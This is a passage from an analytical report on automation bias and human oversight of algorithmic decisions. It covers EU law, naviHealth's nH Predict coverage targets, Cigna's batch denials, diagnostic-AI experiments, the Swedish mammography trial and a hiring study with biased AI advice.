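Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises all require safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

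Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations can try to avoid it by putting an employee at the end of the process. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, warned that such employees may rubber-stamp a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do more. They may also follow the advice to reduce their own responsibility. EU data protection authorities say in their guidance that token review is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

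The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, neither company might have been answerable, because the bank had a human decision-maker. The court instead ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications.

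Reviewers' actual behaviour therefore matters legally, because an organisation cannot rely only on its official procedure. However, the court set no threshold for how often decisions must match the score to show reliance. A high rate of matches would be relevant evidence, but not proof. A record like Poland's could also overstate reliance, because it would not show where caseworkers had changed the inputs.

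The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses automation bias by name. Under Article 14, companies must design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it, or stop the system

Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This category includes many systems that judge eligibility for public benefits, screen job applicants or assess credit.

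The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and hiring.

Many caseworkers in Poland already knew that the tool was poor, so awareness would not have solved the problem. They needed time and permission to disagree. The requirement to give reviewers real authority is more useful, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not itself oblige anyone to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. The article might not have covered the Polish tool anyway, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

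### Does a duty of human review protect people?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that such duties can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. He argued that the policies still make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools, because officials can promise that a person will make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

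Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had been able to review and approve the plan.

The best reply to Green's argument is that its first step is too general. In Allegheny County, child-protection workers avoided many of the mistakes that faulty scores might have caused, and in Dane County the judge set unnecessary cash bail less often than the tool would have. These reviewers had information that the algorithm lacked and real freedom to disagree with it. Removing people can also be dangerous. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. And a person who receives a wrong decision needs an official with the power to change it, even if that official would not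 have noticed the mistake on their own.

This reply justifies human review under good conditions, but not a law that assumes those conditions exist. Green does not call for removing people from decisions either, so the main disagreement is whether an agency should have to prove that its reviewers can catch errors before it relies on them. The evidence favours requiring proof, because reviewers' performance varies so much between organisations.

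Institutions, rather than individual reviewers, ended both the Polish and the Amsterdam tools. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against profiling in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, not an act of parliament, specified the personal data it used, and the government withdrew the tool the following year. In Amsterdam, the city found the bias through its own tests. But outside review works only if officials heed it. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, told the city to abandon Smart Check, more than a year before the model processed its first live application.

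## US health insurers: staff held to an algorithm's predictions

Managers at naviHealth, which oversees patients' care after hospital for American health insurers, gave staff numerical targets for staying close to an algorithm's predictions. This went further than the rule in Poland, where caseworkers had to justify departing from an algorithm. At the insurer Cigna, doctors signed off on denials in batches, spending about a second on each. Both companies say a doctor makes every denial.

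### How nH Predict entered coverage decisions

The patients at naviHealth had Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, which is the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they keep more money when members use less care. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Medicare Advantage plans must cover the same basic services, but they can stop paying when they decide a patient no longer needs the care.

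NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates a patient's hours of therapy, length of stay and discharge date. Ross and Herman (2023) describe how it works in *Finalist*, a series for the health news outlet STAT. A case manager, often a therapist or nurse, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software then compares the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it predicted a stay of 17 days.

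NaviHealth told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the date the algorithm predicted. The case manager then either pressed for more care or recommended that payment stop, and one of naviHealth's physicians made the final decision. If a nursing home objected that a patient was not safe to leave, a training document suggested pointing to similar patients around the country and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?"

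In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

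### A target of 1%

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 case managers had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023 the target became less than 1%. It applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so if the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon had to go back to hospital, so a relapse could help a case manager meet it.

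A target like this suits a whole company much better than one employee. Suppose the algorithm is right on average and predicts 17 days for everyone, but patients' actual needs vary with a standard deviation of 10 days. One case manager had 27 patients, so the predicted total would be 459 days, with a margin of 4.6 days. The patients' total need would vary with a standard deviation of about 52 days (10 × √27), so a case manager who gave every patient exactly the right amount of care would still miss the target about 46% of the time. The chance of missing it would be about 35% with 500 patients and negligible with 100,000.

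NaviHealth says the 1% target is based on company-wide data and is one of several measures, and that managers do not apply it to individual patients or judge employees on it alone. However, one document listed it among a case manager's personal goals for 2023, and a presentation showed case managers' monthly results against it. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, says naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. She and two other former case managers told STAT that the company refused most of their requests to extend patients' stays.

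Some physicians apparently added to this pressure instead of correcting for it. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth says that it did not know of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

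Several former employees found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it. Like many of the Polish caseworkers, they followed advice they disagreed with because departing from it was risky.

The documents are strong evidence that the targets existed, but the evidence of their effect on patients is weaker because it comes from a handful of employees and families. Former staff say they had more freedom before UnitedHealth bought the company, which suggests that the problem was management rather than the software. But a year before the purchase, Walter's insurer stopped paying almost exactly on the predicted date, so close adherence to the predictions did not begin with UnitedHealth.

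### The company's reply and the Senate's figures

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It describes the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need, and says that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. Even if this is true, the algorithm could still have a lot of influence, because the predicted date determined when a case came up for review, and the case manager who prepared the case had a target to meet.

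The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), reported on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The report, by the subcommittee's majority staff, cites STAT for the staff targets, so it does not confirm them independently. Its main new evidence is how often each insurer initially refused requests to admit patients to a skilled nursing facility, the kind of nursing home that provides rehabilitation:

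| Insurer | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's rate rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for the insurer. But Humana had used naviHealth since 2017 without a similar rise, so hiring naviHealth does not by itself explain the change. The figures also cover admissions, whereas the staff targets were for how long patients stayed.

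The sources disagree about whether nH Predict also influenced admissions. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described care coordinators using it "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. The company told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. One current and one former employee told STAT that naviHealth had used it to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

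In 2021, UnitedHealthcare also tested a separate model that could approve requests automatically but had to send the rest to staff. Reviews became faster and denials rose. According to the minutes of an internal committee, denials rose because reviewers found previously missed evidence against requests. Reviewers may instead have treated the lack of an automatic approval as a warning, much as Virginia's judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency.

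### The lawsuit in 2026

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge allowed some claims to proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. These were contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinicians would make coverage decisions.

The families have since won access to much of the company's internal record. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge fully or partly granted six of their seven categories of document requests, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth then sought to add a "filed-rate" defence, which relies on a doctrine limiting lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The families objected in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion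 for Leave* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The judge allowed the change on September 1 and gave them until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). At that point the court had not yet decided whether the families could represent other patients, or whether any of the denials broke the contract.

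### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment, but does not predict anything. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the claim goes to a doctor, who can deny many such claims at once.

ProPublica reported in March 2023, based on internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, writes in the newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that a lawsuit against Cigna alleges a similar rate of about one claim a second. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. It said that PxDx simply matched codes to speed up payment for routine,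 low-cost procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review took place after treatment. Patients whose claims were denied could still have to pay for that treatment.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is enough time to read five words at 250 words a minute. No doctor can open a patient's file in that time, let alone weigh it against the system's result. Doctors will therefore produce the same denials whether or not they trust the system, without exercising judgement about the patient. The average could include a few careful reviews, but not many. If doctors spent a minute on one claim in every hundred, they would have about 0.6 seconds for each of the others.

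Batch denials might still be accurate if the list of accepted diagnoses is good, but that accuracy would come from whoever wrote the list, and the doctor's signature would not improve it.

### What successful appeals can show

Few patients appeal a denial, but most appeals succeed. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023, according to Potter. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and insurers or outside reviewers overturned more than 80% of those appealed. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal and that about 90% of appealed denials are reversed.

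The second figure doesn't measure nH Predict's error rate, although many posts and articles call it a "90% error rate". People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a determined relative or a doctor willing to do the paperwork. An insurer may also change its decision because the appeal included new records. If patients appeal 12% of denials and win 80% of those appeals, about 10% of all denials are overturned. If everyone had appealed, that share could have been anywhere from about 10% (if all the other denials were sound) to about 98% (if none were).

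The US health department's inspector general avoided this problem by checking a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019. It reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many insurers and every kind of care, and it predates the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials, so it is not an error rate for nH Predict either. It does suggest that wrongful denials were common but made up far less than 90% of all denials.

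Patients who won an appeal often got only a few more days of coverage. A former case manager told Ross and Herman that a supervisor had her request new records as soon as a patient won, so the company could start another review. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost the third. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth says it may deny payment again because an obstacle to the patient going home has been resolved, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

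Managers also treated appeals as a sign of poor performance. Lynch says her supervisor told her she had too many and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. This gave case managers a second reason to discourage patients from staying longer, and weakened one of the few ways the company could have learned that its predictions were wrong.

### Who loses when payment stops

Past lengths of stay are a poor guide to what patients need, because they partly reflect what patients could afford. The physician Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that people leave nursing homes early when they cannot pay or have bad insurance. They may also stay longer when they have no family to help them or their home is hard to get around. If poorer patients in the database left too soon, nH Predict will estimate shorter stays for similar patients. Case managers held to a strict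 target then cannot correct for this.

Other NaviHealth rules applied specifically to some of the frailest patients. Until November 2023, frontline staff could not approve rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, or for people whose dementia affected their therapy. Staff had to send these requests to a physician, and a current and a former employee said the physicians usually refused them. NaviHealth disputes this and says the cases were complex enough to need a physician. If the employees are right, the extra human review made care harder to get.

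Appeals can create a gap even when the original denials are equal. If *d* is the share of requests denied, *a* the share of denials appealed and *s* the share of appeals that succeed, the share of requests that stay denied is

D = d × (1 − a × s)

Suppose an insurer denies 20% of requests from each of two groups, and 80% of appeals succeed for both. If one group appeals 20% of its denials and the other 5%, the final denial rates are 16.8% and 19.2%.

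An insurer could widen such a gap by taking more care over patients who are likely to complain. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal and act on them earlier. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision sooner, but the Senate subcommittee's staff point out that this could mean correcting the denials that patients would appeal rather than wrongful denials in general. The emails the staff quote describe a discussion rather than a finished system.

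The subcommittee also describes a federal rule that required insurers, from 2025, to publish how their approval process affected members with low incomes or disabilities. Insurers had to report only overall percentages, which could easily hide a gap in one type of care. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, while its denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%.

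### Rules that require a clinician

Since January 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. They may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end payment based on the prediction alone. Refusals have remained common. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, a 2026 letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, cites newer inspector general figures showing that Humana refused 13.5% of requests for skilled nursing facilities by June 2024, about twice its 2022 rate. These figures do not show whether insurers rely on algorithms less than before.

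Since 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity, and several other states have passed similar laws. These laws mostly do not apply to Medicare Advantage, which federal law governs. A law that required only a clinician's decision would also have changed little at naviHealth or Cigna, where doctors already made the denials. A stronger rule would limit how many cases a doctor may decide in an hour and ban targets that penalise staff for departing from a prediction.

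The same issue arises in WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a trial that brought algorithm-assisted review into traditional Medicare in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and other software to check requests for selected procedures, such as nerve-stimulator implants and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of Medicare's savings. NaviHealth originally offered insurers a similar arrangement. Medicare can adjust the companies' payments for the quality of their reviews, but this may not discourage wrongful refusals that nobody appeals unless Medicare checks those too.

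## Doctors and diagnostic AI: wrong advice, safeguards and unequal accuracy

Cigna's doctors had no time to open a patient's file, so their denials are weak evidence of how doctors weigh a computer's advice. In experiments on diagnostic AI, which is software that suggests what a scan or tissue sample shows, doctors examine each case themselves and researchers know the correct answer. Doctors in these experiments often accept wrong advice. Yet in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists found more breast cancers with AI than without it.

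### Counting correct judgments that turn wrong

In the standard experiment, clinicians judge cases alone and with AI advice that is sometimes wrong, often because researchers deliberately made it wrong. The researchers then count how many correct judgments become incorrect after bad advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest. One kind of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

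In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In another 29, the expert went from wrong to right. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' estimates became more accurate. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. A reversal can happen only when the expert is right and the AI is wrong. If that was true of 100 judgments, for example, experts gave way in 38% of them. But an expert who estimates 24% one day might say 26% two weeks later without any advice. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

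Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Reversals were equally common with and without it (19 of 280 in each condition), but their average error was larger under time pressure (27.8 points, compared with 19.4). With so few reversals, that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI in general is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), experts averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

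More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

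| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The baseline is accuracy with correct advice, not with no advice, so part of each drop comes from losing useful help. But even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

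### When the software gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors stop following software that keeps making mistakes. It describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, after reading that the AI was 96% accurate. The AI's advice was actually right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

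Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The advice in the last block was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants followed the wrong advice 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the AI, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed them.

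Schlicker and colleagues also tested the popular safeguard of making doctors commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. This is meant to make them look properly at the case and treat the advice as a second opinion. A randomly chosen half of the participants worked this way, and in the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that the safeguard failed to help than that it did harm.

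The judgments this group made before seeing the advice did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. However, their confidence in those judgments fell, and it did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the software.

That doubt would be reasonable in any single case. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 24% of all cases (0.96 × 0.25), and the reverse is true in 3% (0.04 × 0.75). Siding with the AI is therefore correct in eight out of nine disagreements. But the two should disagree in only about 27% of cases, and if the AI is always wrong, they will disagree in about 75%. A doctor who considers one patient at a time can easily miss that the disagreements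 are too frequent.

A hospital could count those disagreements across all its doctors. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better able than busy physicians to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor results across many patients.

The trial was artificial. The AI deteriorated within 40 recordings, and in the last block the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings. The mismatch alone probably does not explain the poor results, because judgments made before the advice were not noticeably less accurate. Participants also had no patient to examine and almost no other information. In Allegheny County, by contrast, child-protection workers could check a faulty score against a family's records.

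### Explanations and wording

Another proposed safeguard is to show doctors why the software reached its conclusion, for example by highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighting raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

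In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help doctors catch AI errors. They studied hospital clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from deliberately biased models made the clinicians less accurate. Highlighting the areas that influenced a prediction did not significantly reduce the harm, although it could have revealed that the models were relying on irrelevant features. A doctor still has to judge whether a highlighted area is relevant to the diagnosis.

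Changing the wording of advice had a larger effect in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians. Participants read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about men in a mental health emergency. They had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

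Some participants had no AI, while others got advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was worded either as an instruction ("you should call for police help") or as a finding (the model had flagged the call for a risk of violence).

Without AI, neither clinicians nor other participants were significantly more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for Black men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With biased flags, neither gap was significant.

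The effect on adherence is clearer than the effect on gaps between groups. A biased instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a biased flag had no detectable effect. This fits Albright's finding on bail recommendations in Kentucky.

However, the two versions differed in more than wording, because the instruction version recommended medical help for the other calls, while the flag version showed no flag. Flags also made good advice less effective. When the model was unbiased, an instruction to call the police raised clinicians' odds of doing so by 174%, and a flag raised them by 57%. A hospital that replaces instructions with findings will therefore probably reduce both the harm of biased software and the benefit of accurate software. Adam and colleagues also stated race and religion in the text, which may have made participants more wary.

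More recent trials use advice from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can produce fluent arguments for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Physicians trained in the use of AI could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. The group whose recommendations contained planted errors diagnosed less accurately than the group whose recommendations had none, so neither the training nor the choice fully protected them.

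Surgeons also seem to miss flaws in a model's reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports a study in which Leon and colleagues asked surgeons to rate language models' answers about complex heart operations. After seeing an expert's answer, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. Leon and colleagues conclude that the surgeons had accepted plausible but incorrect reasoning. Some surgeons may instead have changed their ratings because they deferred to the expert.

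### How a fair system widened a gap

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) examines whether patients benefit equally from diagnostic AI. Its main results come from 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors, who diagnosed skin diseases from single photographs. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses before seeing the AI's suggestion. They could then add the suggestion to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

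The task was hard. Without AI, dermatologists included the correct disease among their diagnoses for 38% of images, and primary-care doctors did so for 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was 4 percentage points lower for dark skin than for light skin.

The basic version of the AI was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, it raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care doctors. But it widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by 5 percentage points among primary-care doctors, with no significant widening among dermatologists.

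A fair system can widen a gap because doctors decide which suggestions to accept. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the AI is right and the doctor is wrong, and *a* the share of those in which the doctor accepts the suggestion. Let *w* be the share in which the AI is wrong and the doctor is right, and *y* the share of those in which the doctor yields. The gain in accuracy is

G = r × a − w × y

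Suppose *r* is 40%, *w* is 5% and *y* is 20% for both skin tones, but doctors accept 30% of the helpful suggestions for light skin and 20% for dark skin. Accuracy rises by 11 points for light skin and 7 points for dark skin. Both groups benefit, but the accuracy gap between them grows by 4 points even though the software is equally good for both.

Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care doctors know less about which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for instance, is typically a red or pink bullseye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. A doctor who knows only the red version might reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. In support of it, they found that primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light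 skin without AI.

The experiment is probably better evidence of how a gap can grow than of its usual size. The researchers chose the eight main diseases partly because dermatologists expected accuracy to differ by skin tone, and a photograph gives a doctor much less information than an examination.

Doctors in this experiment abandoned a correct leading diagnosis for a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Primary-care doctors seldom had a correct leading diagnosis to abandon, which makes the comparison with the heart-sound results look more favorable than it is. If they were right in 13% of the cases in which the AI was wrong, 2% would be about one in seven of their correct diagnoses. The doctors in the experiment also learned the right answer after every image, which gave them a chance to notice the AI's mistakes, and the instructions warned that it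 was not perfectly accurate.

Doctors chose the AI's suggestion as their leading diagnosis 9 percentage points less often when the button for doing so was at the bottom of the list instead of the top. Their leading diagnoses were also correct less often, by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 points among primary-care doctors.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can help in everyday care comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women who had mammograms in 2021 and 2022. Half were randomly assigned to the usual reading of each mammogram by two radiologists, and half to reading with AI. The last row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the trial's first 80,000 women.

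| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The detection rate in the first row is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The detection rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and about 262 without it.

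Radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, and the trial has not yet shown how many there are of each kind. It does provide good evidence that radiologists could do 44% less reading without missing more cancers.

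### Why the trial and the experiments can both be right

The AI in Sweden gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Much of the benefit could therefore come from directing radiologists' attention to the riskiest tenth of mammograms, where most cancers are, rather than from showing doctors a diagnosis.

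Other rules limited the damage that wrong advice could do:

- Radiologists read each mammogram first without the AI's marks on suspicious areas, and then with them if there were any.
- The software showed marks only for scores of 8 to 10, about 30% of mammograms.
- Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.
- Radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting, where two of them decided together.

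The AI still had influence under these rules. Radiologists could always see the score, and they were told to call back the women with the riskiest 1% of mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This instruction resembles Allegheny County's default of investigating the highest-scoring families. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it does not show how much each rule contributed.

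The laboratory studies also tend to concentrate on what doctors do when the advice is wrong, while the Swedish trial measured the results for all women, including the many cases in which the software was right. Under the formula for the gain in accuracy, the same behaviour by doctors can produce a gain or a loss, depending on how often the advice is helpful or harmful. Suppose doctors accept half of the helpful suggestions and half of the harmful ones. If the AI makes helpful suggestions in 8% of cases and harmful ones in 2%, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. If an experimenter plants enough errors to change those figures to 5% and 25%, accuracy falls by 10 points.

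The Swedish radiologists may therefore have been just as prone to automation bias as the people in the experiments. The trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show what would happen if the software deteriorated. Deterioration is a realistic risk. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's software in Britain's National Health Service, reports that the cutoff had to be reset in live use because the new mammograms differed from the earlier ones.

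Another way to limit automation bias is to hide the AI's result at first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything. This worked better than conventional reading, but it requires two radiologists for every mammogram, so, unlike the Swedish procedure, it would not save reading time.

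The Swedish study collected no data on race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether women of different ethnic backgrounds benefited equally. Detection improved by similar amounts across ages and levels of breast density. Dense tissue can hide tumours, and among women with extremely dense breasts, detection rose from 60% to 71.1%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication. The British evaluation compared demographic groups and found no systematic differences in the software's performance. But it tested the software without letting it affect patients' care, and the skin-disease experiment shows that software with equal accuracy across groups can still help some patients more than others once doctors decide when to follow it.

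## Hiring, college admissions and grading: how reviewers use AI advice

Employers and colleges almost never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, so it is hard to tell whether they were right to follow an AI's advice. In medicine, a biopsy can show whether a doctor was right to follow an AI's reading of a scan. Employers and colleges also have a limited number of places, so advice that helps one applicant usually hurts another. Grading is easier to study because some exam answers have a correct mark, so researchers can measure how far teachers correct a wrong mark suggested by an AI.

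### Screening job applicants with racially biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, tested whether people correct for racial bias in AI hiring advice. The researchers analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 members of the American public recruited online. Each participant screened candidates for four jobs, either all well paid, such as nurse practitioner, or all poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

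For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, according to other volunteers who had rated their work histories beforehand. Two of these four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student and heritage groups signalled their race. Participants who passed the check therefore had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

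Participants received no AI advice for the first job. For the other three, they received neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. To set the moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues measured how often three real language models favoured White candidates, then used those rates or reversed them. The table shows how often participants chose more White than non-White candidates, with the share of advice that favoured White candidates in brackets.

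| AI advice | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
| Moderately against White candidates | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
| Severely in favour of White candidates | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
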